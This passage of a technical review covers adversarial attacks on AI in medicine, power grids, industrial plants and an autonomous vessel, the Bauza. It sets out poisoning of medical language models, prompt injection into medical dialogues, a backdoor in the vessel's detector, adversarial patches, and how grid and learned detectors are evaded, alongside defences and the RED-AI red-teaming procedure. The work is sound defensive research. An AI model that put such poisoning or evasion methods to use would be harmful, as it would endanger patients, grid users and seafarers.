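Companies train large language models on web text, much of it unchecked. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues added false medical text to the Pile, a popular training dataset. They used AI to write 150,000 false articles within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. In one test they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, the word fragments a model processes, with vaccine misinformation. Replacing this 0.001% of the text took 2,000 articles and increased harmful content from the resulting model by 4.8%.

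If the rise is proportional, a model that would have given 100 harmful answers gives about 105. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, but an unpoisoned model would also make some of those errors. The poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the poisoned share would stay at 0.001%. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough at every model size, which suggests that a larger model might not need more poisoned documents. However, no honest text counteracted their trigger phrase, while a false claim about vaccines has to outweigh many true ones.

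An attacker could plant false articles without breaking into any system. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, describes hiding them in a web page's code, where visitors do not see them but programs that collect training text pick them up. The team altered the dataset directly, so the experiment does not show how many planted pages would get past a company's filters.

Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. They cover many subjects, so errors about one barely change the total score. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and the poisoning causes one more wrong answer, the score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the harm also appeared in replies to adversarial prompts, and ordinary exam questions are not written to provoke such replies. An attacker with access to the finished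 model can get a similar result without changing the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports planting false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's parameters while maintaining its performance on other biomedical tasks.

Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of harmful outputs, and 81.3% of the outputs it flagged were harmful. It runs on ordinary computers and works with any model. But it covers only the relationships in the database, so it may flag a correct answer about a new treatment until someone adds that treatment.

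The check might also help against attackers who tamper with the conversation rather than the model. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, inserted malicious instructions into simulated dialogues between patients and commercial models. The attacks succeeded in 94.4% of trials, and some of the unsafe advice involved drugs as dangerous in pregnancy as thalidomide.

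### Altered scans

An attacker who edits a medical scan to add or remove signs of disease can mislead both a radiologist and a diagnostic model, even if both read the altered image correctly. Similarly, a route planner can respond correctly to a false position.

*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test with 17 radiologists in six countries. Only seven noticed that some of the X-rays were fake before the researchers told them, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once the radiologists knew, they distinguished real X-rays from ones made with ChatGPT with 75% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. More experienced radiologists did no better.

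Fake X-rays based on a real one are harder to spot than those generated from text alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, gave two commercial image generators normal chest X-rays and told them to produce versions showing a disease. Four radiologists identified 34.0% of the results as fake, compared with 56.1% of the X-rays that the same generators made from a text description alone. They also marked 7.6% of genuine X-rays as fake. The radiologists were looking for fakes, unlike a doctor on an ordinary shift.

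Removing signs of disease from a scan may be more dangerous than adding them. A doctor who sees a suspicious spot will often order another scan, which could expose the forgery, but a patient whose scan looks clean may go home without further tests. In *Auditing Sybil* (2026), two radiologists examined 40 small blocks cut from lung CT scans. Half showed healthy tissue, and software had removed a nodule from each of the others. The radiologists were right about 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They might do better with a whole scan, which would give them more to compare.

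Attackers do not have full control over such edits. In *RoentMod* (2025), radiologists judged about 93% of 800 edited chest X-rays realistic, but the software added a requested lung nodule only 70% of the time. It also often added conditions the researchers had not requested.

*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) cites research in which programs for detecting forged scans rejected many genuine images and performed poorly on images from unfamiliar generators. *CTForensics* (2026) reports better results for a detector designed for CT scans and tested on images from ten generators. The RSNA release recommends attaching a cryptographic signature when the scanner captures the image. Any later change to the image would invalidate the signature, whichever generator the attacker used, but an attacker who controlled the scanner could still sign a false image.

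Fraudsters have the clearest motive. The RSNA release raises the possibility of a lawsuit based on an invented fracture, which would need no break-in because the claimant would submit the image. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged two marketing executives in June 2025 with using AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products. The recordings allegedly supported about $703 million in false claims. The alleged scheme involved no altered scans, but it shows how much money a convincing false record can be worth.

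The motive for altering a stranger's scan is less clear. An extortionist who has broken into a hospital could lock its records instead and get attention at once. Altering scans would suit someone who wanted to harm a particular patient unnoticed, or to make doctors distrust every image in the archive. Poisoning a language model would suit a propagandist or the seller of a dubious treatment, neither of whom needs to choose the victims.

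### False readings in a power grid

A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs to know, so it estimates the state of the network from meter readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could falsify this estimate without setting off the usual alarm. The estimation method in the paper is statistical and uses no trained model.

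In a common simplified model of the grid, the readings *z* depend on the state *x* through

*z = Hx + e,*

where the matrix *H* represents the network's layout and electrical properties, and *e* is the meters' error. There are normally more readings than unknowns. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, giving more weight to more accurate meters:

*x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz.*

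*W* contains the weights. The control centre then calculates the residual, *z − Hx̂*, the difference between the actual readings and those predicted from the estimate. If the residual's length, *‖z − Hx̂‖*, exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad.

Suppose the attacker adds *a = Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any error the attacker wants in the estimate. The new estimate is

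*(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,*

and the new residual is

*(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.*

The estimate has moved by *c* and the residual has not changed. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones will too.

For example, if two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and both read 10, the estimate is 10 and the residuals are zero.

| Added to the meters | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
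|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 to both | 12 and 12 | 12 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 to one | 12 and 10 | 11 | +1 and −1 |

The last case triggers the alarm if τ is below the length of the residual, about 1.4. The test detects disagreement between meters, so it misses an attack that adds the same error to both. A vessel that compares its sensors has the same weakness if an attacker can falsify their readings consistently.

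The attacker can also exploit the error that the test tolerates. If τ is 0.5, adding 2.5 to one meter's reading and 2 to the other's gives an estimate of 12.25 and a residual of about 0.35, which is below the threshold.

In simulations reported in the longer 2011 version of the study, an attacker could usually introduce a specific error into one part of the estimate by altering only 10 of the 1,122 meters in a standard test network. An ordinary computer can do the calculation quickly, but getting the necessary access is difficult. The attacker must know the network's current layout, which changes often with maintenance and faults and is normally available only in control centres. They must also tamper with meters in protected places or intercept their data. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that experienced operators might notice something odd, and that the simplified model becomes inaccurate for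 large grids.

One response is to check whether the estimate is plausible as well as consistent. If the quantity in the example is nearly always between 9 and 11, a reading of 12 is suspicious even when both meters agree. A detector trained on past readings can learn much subtler patterns of this kind, but it also gives the attacker a model to evade. If *D* is the detector's suspicion score and *d* its alarm threshold, the attacker looks for a *c* that does damage while keeping

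*D(z + Hc) < d.*

Every choice of *c* passes the residual test, so the attacker can search for one that also gets past the detector. A small error that grows slowly is an obvious candidate, as it is in GNSS spoofing. The detector still makes the attack harder, because it rules out large and sudden errors. Its score is also visible only inside the control centre, so an outsider would probably have to practise on a substitute model trained on similar readings.

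### AI in industrial plants

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance advises operators to understand AI's risks, check whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes.

The guidance treats AI that gives advice differently from AI that controls equipment. A model that predicts when a generator will need repair can work on data sent out of the plant's network, with no lasting connection back in. An intruder who takes over the model then has no direct route to the machinery, although false advice could still mislead the staff. For AI that controls equipment, the guidance recommends safety limits and points where a person has to approve a change, because problems can "escalate before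 operators become aware of them". It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

Much of the document concerns ordinary failures, such as false alarms and models that become less accurate as a plant changes, but it also tells operators to plan for poisoned data and adversarial inputs. The same precautions often help against both ordinary failures and attacks, since a worker who checks a model's output against a separate temperature sensor may catch an error whatever caused it.

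Under the guidance, a plant should return to conventional automation or manual control when its AI fails, whereas the Bauza's AI takes over when manual control fails. Plants may not be able to sustain manual control for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

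The recorded attacks on these plants resemble the tanker break-ins. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on exposed industrial controls at American and British water and energy suppliers. TechRadar's *How did Iran manage to knock a UK power generator offline* (August 2026) attributes a four-day outage to Iran.

In some of these cases, the attacker used AI as a tool. Kovacs (2026), in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*, reports that US agencies warned of attacks on programmable controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intruder who used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI against a Mexican water utility. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) reports that the AI identified a control-system interface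 as a valuable target without being told to look for one. The AI's attempts to guess the password failed. None of these reports describes an attacker deceiving a plant's own model.

### Access, speed and the chance to step in

The table compares these targets with the Bauza. The times are rough estimates, since no study has measured them side by side.

| Target | What the attacker has to reach | How soon harm could follow | Who could step in |
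|---|---|---|---|
| Medical language model | Public web pages | Months, after a company trains its next model | A doctor, or only the patient |
| Scan in a hospital | The image archive | Hours to weeks | The radiologist or treating doctor |
| Grid estimate | Several meters or their data, and the network's layout | Minutes to hours, once someone acts on the estimate | Control-room staff |
| AI controlling a plant | The control network or the model's supplier | Seconds to hours | Staff on site |
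| Bauza with its link down | The camera's view | Seconds to minutes | Nobody |

Web pages are the easiest land-based targets to reach, but the attacker has to wait for a company to collect the text and cannot choose who will read the result. Grids and plants can fail much faster, but their operators keep the important data behind fences and firewalls. Neither delay nor restricted access protects the Bauza, because anyone with a boat can get in front of its camera and a collision could follow within minutes. The attacker would still need a patch that works at sea or a backdoor planted beforehand.

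A person can correct an error only with information that the attacker has not changed. Control-room staff are no more likely than the software to detect a false but consistent estimate unless they telephone the substation. A doctor can repeat a scan, and a plant worker can walk over and read a gauge. But the 2025 guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it, so even workers on site could be unable to take over.

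## Defences that harden the model or compare the sensors

The Bauza has nobody on board to notice a deception, so its software has to detect it. Developers can make the detector harder to fool, or they can compare its output with data from other sensors. The most important test of either defence is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Many defences that seem strong turn out to be weak when tested this way.

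### Training the detector on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Ordinary training minimises the loss *L* on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that keep it small under the worst change an attacker could make:

*choose θ to minimise the average of [the largest L(f(x + M·δ), y) over all allowed δ].*

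*f* is the detector, *x* an image, *y* its correct labels and δ the attacker's change to the image. The mask *M* is 1 where the attacker can alter the image and 0 elsewhere, so it is 1 over a small area for a patch and over the whole image for a faint pattern.

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on both kinds of change at once. They measured average precision in detecting people, on a scale from 0 to 100, and assumed attackers who knew each defence. An ordinary Faster R-CNN detector scored 96.2 on clean pictures and 37.3 when people carried patches. After the new training, it scored 95.4 and 77.6. Against clothing covered in an adversarial pattern, which is closer to a camouflaged hull than a patch is, the score rose from 0.2 to 60.2.

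The gain depended on which attacks the training included. Detectors trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against patches, slightly worse than detectors with no defence. Adding the faint pattern raised the score to 72.8, and concentrating each patch on the areas that most affected the loss raised it to 77.6.

Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family, which includes the Bauza's detector. Their method starts from a network already trained to resist attacks, and nobody had published one for YOLO. Starting from such a network, they trained Faster R-CNN in 44 hours on eight graphics cards, which many developers could do.

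In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) designed a patch against a YOLO detector, trained the detector to resist it, then designed a new patch against the hardened detector, repeating the cycle for five rounds. The detector's score on clean pictures barely changed. Every hardened detector resisted the first patch better than the original did, but patches from later rounds did more damage on average. The researchers conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough.

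A detector can also lose resistance it has already gained. In one version of the experiment, each round of training used only the three newest patches, and the resulting detectors handled the previous round's patches worse than the detectors before them had. Keeping all the old patches in the training data solved this. A developer who hardens a ship detector after each new attack should keep the old examples in the training data.

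### Compressing the image

JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and that detail may include a faint adversarial pattern. A developer can compress images before they reach a finished detector, without retraining the detector.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested this on a classifier of everyday photographs. With JPEG in place, the classifier correctly classified 70.3% of unaltered pictures. An attacker who could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 steps reduced this to 65.7% without knowing about the compression, and to 5.2% when they did know. Because JPEG's rounding gives an attacker no useful gradient, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the compression and calculated gradients through that.

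Some newer compression methods fill in realistic detail to replace what they discard, and these were harder to defeat. After 400 attack steps, the classifier's accuracy was 0.3% with JPEG and 19% with one of the newer methods, though that method also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 62%. After only 10 attack steps, accuracy with the same method was 36%, so testing with a short attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is.

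Compression may remain more effective against patches. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked models that control robots and found that fairly strong JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate to 2%. When the attacker accounted for the compression, the rate rose to 28.7%, still well below the rate without a defence.

Distant vessels and buoys occupy few pixels in an image, and Walter and colleagues warn in their 2025 study that compression can remove them along with the adversarial pattern. They consider this a much larger problem than the attacks, because it would affect every voyage, even when there is no attacker.

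### Finding and removing patches

A patch detector searches the picture for areas that look like adversarial patterns, and the software blanks those areas before the main detector runs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences, most of this general kind, on 94,000 pictures containing patches. Averaged over eleven object detectors, average precision for detecting people was 30.7 without a defence and about 76 with each of the three best defences.

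One of those three, PAD, took around 30 seconds per picture, during which a boat at 10 knots covers about 150 metres. Another, NutNet, took 71 milliseconds per picture, which allows about 14 frames a second. That is too slow to process every frame from the Bauza's camera but should be plenty for a slow boat.

PAD also performed worse on printed patches photographed with a phone, because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. The same mistake at sea would erase a real vessel from the image, and the Bauza would carry on towards it. Van Etten found that patches can be easier to detect than the vehicles under them, which suggests it would be safer for the Bauza to treat a patch as a contact and stop.

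Patches that resemble ordinary pictures got past most of the defences in the comparison. They were also much weaker. Undefended detectors still scored 71 to 73 against two natural-looking kinds, compared with 34 to 44 against three conspicuous ones. An attacker therefore gives up some strength for concealment. Retraining the patch detectors on a wider range of patterns improved their results by about 15 points on average.

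Patch detectors lose much of their advantage when the attacker plans for them. In Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, the patch detector NAPGuard raised Faster R-CNN's score from 46.4 to 85.8. In Li and colleagues' tests, where the attacker knew about NAPGuard, it raised the score only from 37.3 to 47.0. The two teams used different patches, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks and found that PAD largely withstood them, apparently because it relies on a large, complex model whose gradients are hard to exploit.

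Adapting an attack to a particular defence used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* tested how often language models could do this unaided, and in March 2025 the most successful one broke 21% of the real published defences in the benchmark. Language models have become far better at programming since then, so the figure is probably higher now.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no patch within stated limits can defeat it, even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. Many such defences use masks to blank out one part of the picture after another, chosen so that at least one mask completely covers any patch up to a certain size.

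Suppose the model outputs "ship" for a clean picture of a ship under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the output for the unmasked picture to "no ship". One of the masks hides the entire patch, so the picture under that mask is the same as it would have been without the attack, and the output is still "ship". The two outputs disagree, so the software raises an alarm, whatever pattern the attacker puts on the patch.

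The proof applies only to pictures that meet its conditions. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some pictures that earlier methods could not certify because the model misclassified them or gave different answers for their masked versions. A distant ship would often be a difficult case, because a mask large enough to cover a patch might also cover the ship.

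The defender also has to assume a maximum patch size, but an attacker may use a larger patch. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation that masking requires but leaves patches of unknown size to future work.

Two certified methods, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, protect object detectors from patches that hide objects. DetectorGuard raises an alert when it finds signs of an object that the ordinary detector's boxes do not explain. It reduces performance on clean images by less than 1%, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025). Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on one YOLO model attacked with a single patch. They measured average precision of about 69 for each, compared with 87 for NutNet, which has no proven guarantee. A developer therefore has to choose between better typical performance and a guarantee that a clever attacker cannot defeat. ObjectSeeker's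 computing time also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

### How the fusion method scores a contact

These defences all examine images for tampering, so none would help against a false AIS message. A second sensor might help, but adding one does not automatically protect the first. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that driving software that combines a camera with radar was still very sensitive to attacks on the camera. It recommends that the software check whether the two sensors agree, but did not test this.

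Walter and colleagues tested several defences on data from the Bauza. Their Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR) method begins with three YOLOv8 detectors, one each for the camera picture, the radar display and the AIS display. Using an image detector for AIS is questionable, since AIS messages arrive as digital data that software can read directly. Detecting contacts from the display image also allows an attacker to create a false AIS contact by altering pixels.

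The software then has to work out which contacts on the different displays are the same object. It converts positions with a homography, a table of nine numbers that maps one flat view onto another:

*p′ = Hp, where p = (x, y, 1).*

*H* is the table and *p* is a point on the radar display. Dividing *p′* by its third number gives the matching point in the camera image. The sea is flat enough for this to work approximately, but the correct *H* changes whenever the boat pitches or rolls. Walter and colleagues allow for errors by treating each converted position as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution, so a near match can still count.

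Each contact goes through three checks:

- The multisensor check tests whether the other sensors that should detect the object have detected it.
- The position check tests whether the sensors place it close enough together.
- The size check compares the length and width in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, decides whether the combination is plausible.

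The team added the size check after finding that a false AIS ship placed over a real buoy could fool a basic fusion system, because the buoy provided matching radar and camera contacts. But the buoy's radar echo is much too small for an oil tanker, so the size check should expose the deception.

After each check, the software raises or lowers the contact's score by a fixed amount:

*Cₖ = clip(Cₖ₋₁ + δₖ · sₖ).*

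*Cₖ* is the score after check *k*, and *sₖ* is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The developer chooses the step δₖ, and the clip function keeps the score between 0 and 1. Suppose each step is 0.2 and a contact's score starts at 0.60. If the contact passes every check, its score rises to 0.80, then to 1, and stays there. If it fails every check, its score falls to 0.40, 0.20 and then 0.

Walter and colleagues also give a summary formula, which adds the three adjustments together and clips only once. It does not always give the same result as their step-by-step algorithm:

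| Starting score and results | Clipping after each check | Clipping once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90: pass, pass, fail | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.1, clipped to 1.0 |
| 0.10: fail, fail, pass | 0, 0, 0.2 | −0.1, clipped to 0 |

A false tanker on top of a buoy would produce the first row, because it passes the first two checks and fails the third, the one designed to catch it. The summary formula still gives it full confidence, and the algorithm gives 0.8, which is also a weak warning. A developer could give the size check more weight by increasing its step.

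The system shows the score to an operator ashore and does not block any contact. Walter and colleagues suggest that later versions could use the score in navigation, where a wrong score would matter much more.

### The four experiments

The team tested the method on screen recordings that the Bauza made off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They measured the squared error of each score. A real contact should score 1 and a false one 0, so a false contact that scores 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49. The table gives the average squared errors, and lower is better.

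| Test | Sample | Detectors alone | Fusion method | Other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 scenarios | 0.17 | 0.12 | None tested |
| Altered images | 100 scenarios | 0.50 | 0.32 | JPEG 0.20, added noise 0.50 |
| Camera patches | Test sample not given | 0.25 | 0.00 | Adversarial training 0.20 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 100 scenarios | 0.51 | 0.00 | None tested |
| Three false contacts | 100 scenarios | 0.64 | 0.51 | None tested |
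| Five false contacts | 100 scenarios | 0.62 | 0.44 | None tested |

All the contacts in the test without an attack were real, so any method that raised scores would have done well. The fusion method reduced the average error, but the standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.17 to 0.24. This suggests the method raised the scores of most real contacts and lowered those of some.

In the test with altered images, an evolutionary search changed pixels to create false radar and AIS contacts. The fusion method reduced the error by 35%, while JPEG compression reduced it by 61%, but less consistently. The average score of a false contact fell from 0.69 to 0.54 with fusion and to 0.33 with JPEG. Both scores are above the Bauza's threshold of 0.3, so a typical false contact would still have stopped the boat.

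The patches in the third test made the camera's detector report objects that did not exist. The fusion method gave each of these false objects a score of zero because nothing on radar or AIS matched it. Adversarial training with 197 extra patches, about a tenth of the training data, helped much less. The fusion result is the best in the study, but it covers only false contacts. The study did not measure the more dangerous case, in which a patch hides a real ship.

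Walter and colleagues report reductions of "up to" 100% for false AIS and radar signals, but the reduction was 100% only with a single false contact. It was 20% with three and 29% with five. They write that the method improves with more false contacts because it has more information to compare. The reduction did improve between three and five, but both results are far worse than the result for one. A likely explanation is that several false signals can confirm each other. This is a serious weakness, because someone who can broadcast one false AIS ship can easily broadcast three.

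The researchers added the measured attacks to recordings of real voyages, so these tests were digital. The team also demonstrated attacks and defences at sea but did not publish success rates for those trials. The full system took 0.28 seconds per image on the team's hardware, compared with 0.10 for the detectors alone. A boat at 10 knots travels about 1.4 metres in 0.28 seconds, so the delay hardly matters unless the onboard computer is much slower.

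### A real boat that only the camera detects

A kayak or a small wooden boat may carry no AIS transmitter and return only a faint radar echo. The fusion method cannot distinguish such a boat from a patch, because both are camera contacts that no other sensor confirms. With steps of 0.2, a real boat that starts with a score of 0.60 and fails every check ends at 0. If the Bauza used this score to decide whether to stop, it would not stop for that boat.

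Smaller steps would reduce the danger but not remove it. With steps of 0.1, the same boat would end at 0.30, just enough to stop the Bauza. The vessel in the Plymouth team's bad-weather picture would fall from 0.57 to 0.27, and the Bauza would not stop for it.

The multisensor check is meant to penalise a contact for lacking a match on another sensor only when a match should exist, for example when a ship is within radar range. In the patch test, the system disregarded contacts that seemed large enough for radar to detect but did not appear on it. For a small boat, the software would have to judge whether to expect a radar echo, which depends on the boat's size, material and distance, and on the waves. None of the experiments measured how often the check penalised real small boats.

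The same rule could help an attacker who hides a boat from the camera. If the boat does not transmit AIS, only radar detects it. The rule then lowers confidence in the correct radar contact because no other sensor matches it.

A safer rule for a boat like the Bauza would raise a contact's score when sensors agree but never let disagreement push the score below the stopping threshold. But anyone could then stop the boat with a single false signal, which a navy might find unacceptable in a war.

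### Attackers who know the checks

Walter and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker who knew the fusion rules. In the test with altered images, for example, they searched for changes that would raise the confidence of false radar and AIS contacts, but did not try to give those contacts matching positions or sizes, as an adaptive attacker would.

An attacker can most simply pass the size check by broadcasting a false AIS ship no larger than the real buoy at the same position. Walter and colleagues reply that this gains the attacker little, which is true for the Bauza because a real buoy in view would stop the boat anyway. A false AIS ship with a false radar echo of the right size is more dangerous. The method relies on the assumption that radar is very hard to spoof. If an attacker manages it, the false readings match and pass the check, as coordinated false meter readings do in a power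 grid.

A false GNSS position could cause the checks to lower the confidence scores of real ships. If spoofing shifts the Bauza's own position by 500 metres, every accurate AIS position appears about 500 metres from the matching radar echo, and all of those contacts could fail the position check. The disagreement is a valuable warning, but the software should not respond by lowering the scores of real ships. If every contact is displaced by the same distance in the same direction, the software should treat the Bauza's GNSS position as unreliable.

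### Whether a vessel moves like the class it appears to be

When a camera and a radar give conflicting readings at a single moment, the software may not be able to tell which is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests looking at how the readings change over time. *When appearance and motion disagree*, published in November 2026, uses movement to expose a different deception, a hostile boat disguised as a harmless one. A check for missing contacts does not catch this disguise, because the camera and the radar both detect the boat.

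The study considers a port with a shore camera and radar. If radar detects something that the camera does not, the system raises an alarm, whereas the Plymouth method would lower the contact's score. If both detect a boat and the camera's model classifies it as, say, a pleasure boat, the software compares its movement with what is normal for pleasure boats. It checks the boat's speed and its closing rate, which is how fast the distance to the port shrinks:

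*closing rate = v · cos φ.*

Here *v* is the boat's speed and φ is the angle between its course and the direction of the port. For pleasure boats, the limits were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate. The study chose limits that about 5% of ordinary approaches would exceed.

The models of normal movement came from a week of American AIS records from June 2023, with 95,849 tracks from 13,174 vessels. There is no public recording of a USV attacking a port, so each test case is a real approach by an ordinary boat with the last part replaced by a simulated attack. The table shows how many attacks each check caught when the boat looked like a pleasure boat and began its attack within four nautical miles.

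| Simulated attack | Caught by speed | Caught by closing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at 10 knots | 11% | 27% |
| Straight at 15 knots | 12% | 94% |
| Straight at 20 knots | 12% | 95% |
| Straight at 30 knots | 96% | 99% |
| 20 knots, 60° off the direct course | 11% | 27% |
| 30 knots, 70° off the direct course | 99% | 27% |

The 27% for the straight approach at 10 knots should not count as success, because the ordinary part of the track caused those alarms, not the attack. The last two rows show what an attacker who knows the limits could do. A boat at 20 knots that steers 60° away from the direct course closes at only 10 knots, and both checks usually miss it. At 30 knots and 70°, its closing rate is about as low, but the speed check catches it.

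Evading both checks slows the attacker down. A boat that starts six nautical miles away and keeps its closing rate below 10.9 knots needs at least 31 minutes to arrive, and a patrol might notice it in that time. The attacker can also approach at an angle and turn towards the port in the last mile. When boats did this, the checks caught 92% of them, but with a median warning of only half a minute.

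Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary approaches and 12.3% of those by pleasure boats. A port with 200 pleasure boats approaching each day would get about 25 false alarms from them, so guards might start to ignore the system.

The camera's classification contributed less than the study's title suggests, because most of the protection came from measuring how fast a boat approached. With the same limits for every class of vessel, the closing-rate check still caught 91% of straight attacks at 15 knots and 90% at 20 knots. The class seemed to matter more for sailing boats, but those results came from only five trips.

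The study also used AIS records in place of radar data throughout. These records contain no radar noise or broken tracks, and they omit small boats that do not transmit. The simulated boats changed speed instantly. The study assumed that the software had already matched each camera detection to the right radar track, which can be difficult in a crowded harbour, and that the attacker could not falsify the radar data.

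An autonomous vessel could not use these limits unchanged, because the point it has to protect is moving. Two harmless boats that meet head-on at 10 knots each close at 20 knots, almost twice the limit for pleasure boats. The software would first have to subtract the vessel's own motion, and an error in the vessel's measured speed or heading would then make other boats appear to move suspiciously.

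## How vessel AI is tested and what the rules require

To judge a defence added to a vessel's AI, someone has to attack the system, because running the detector on clean pictures doesn't show whether the defence works. In this practice, called red teaming, security specialists act as the adversary with the owner's permission and report what they find. Walter and colleagues wrote a red-teaming procedure for AI systems, called RED-AI, and refined it while testing the Bauza. They knew of no earlier public framework for checking the security of AI on autonomous vessels.

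### The RED-AI procedure

RED-AI is a five-stage checklist that testers can shorten or extend to suit the system. It resembles the plan for a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a computer network.

The testers and the owner first agree on whether to examine the model's whole life cycle or only the finished version, what is off limits, whom to call if something goes wrong and how to disclose any flaws. They also choose where to test. A simulator or a physical copy is safer than the vessel itself but may behave differently. The Plymouth team worked off Plymouth, at a NATO exercise in Portugal and in a laboratory with marine equipment. The team used Yellow Tin instead of the Bauza for the riskiest trials.

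The testers then gather information from public sources, such as academic papers and code repositories, and from the owner's staff and documents. They find out who trained the model, whether the developers reused public data or a ready-made model, whether the model keeps learning after delivery, and whether it outputs exact confidence scores. They use this information to build a threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, so that they don't waste time trying every published attack method.

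During evaluation, testers examine how the developers collect data, train the model and dispose of both. They try evasion, poisoning, extraction and inversion attacks, with and without knowledge of the model's internals. They may also combine attacks, for example by using an extracted copy of the model to design an adversarial patch. They then consider when each attack would do the most harm, how likely it is, and whether the vessel would recognise a false or failed sensor.

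The testers report the flaws, their possible effects and the fixes they recommend. They also list what they could not examine and what each defence assumes. After the owner makes the fixes, the testers check that they work. RED-AI recommends further tests from time to time as attacks change, but it sets no interval.

The Bauza trial shows that a team can carry out RED-AI on a real vessel and find real flaws, but not how many flaws it missed. Walter and colleagues call the procedure highly effective because it uncovered many flaws in the vessel's AI. This is limited evidence because they developed RED-AI partly on the same boats, the detector had no defences against such attacks, and no second team tried a different procedure for comparison.

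### How the team ranked the threats

RED-AI ranks threats by how easy the attack is, what the attacker gains and what effect the attack has. Walter and colleagues ranked the threats in prose, without scores, and the table puts their reasoning side by side.

| Threat to the Bauza | Ease | Gain | Effect | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Requires access to the training data | A collision that blocks a port or channel | Worked on a boat at sea | One of the most effective |
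| Patch | Requires only a place in the camera's view | The same | Worked in a digital test | One of the most likely |
| Change to pixels across the image | Requires live access to the video | Little, as simpler sabotage is possible with that access | Worked on a stored picture | Less likely |
| Extraction | Requires many queries | A model to practise on | Not tested | Minimal risk |
| Inversion | Requires many queries | Little, as the pictures are not sensitive | Not tested | Minimal risk |

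It is still unclear whether the developers should deal with the backdoor or the patch first. Both attacks could cause the same collision, so the order depends on which is more likely to succeed. The backdoor is better supported by evidence, but the attacker has to get access to the developers' data, and nobody has estimated how often an outsider could do that. The ranking is also specific to the Bauza. Extraction would matter more to a company that had spent millions on its model.

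Walter and colleagues withheld the full report and some details of the scope as confidential, and kept the supporting data private for security reasons. They also left the reporting and retesting stages out of the published account to avoid repetition, so readers cannot tell which fixes the Bauza's developers made or whether the attacks still worked afterwards. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a complete list of unfixed flaws would help an attacker, but a retest is the only part of the procedure that shows whether a vessel has become safer.

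### A catalogue of attacks and a test of the whole system

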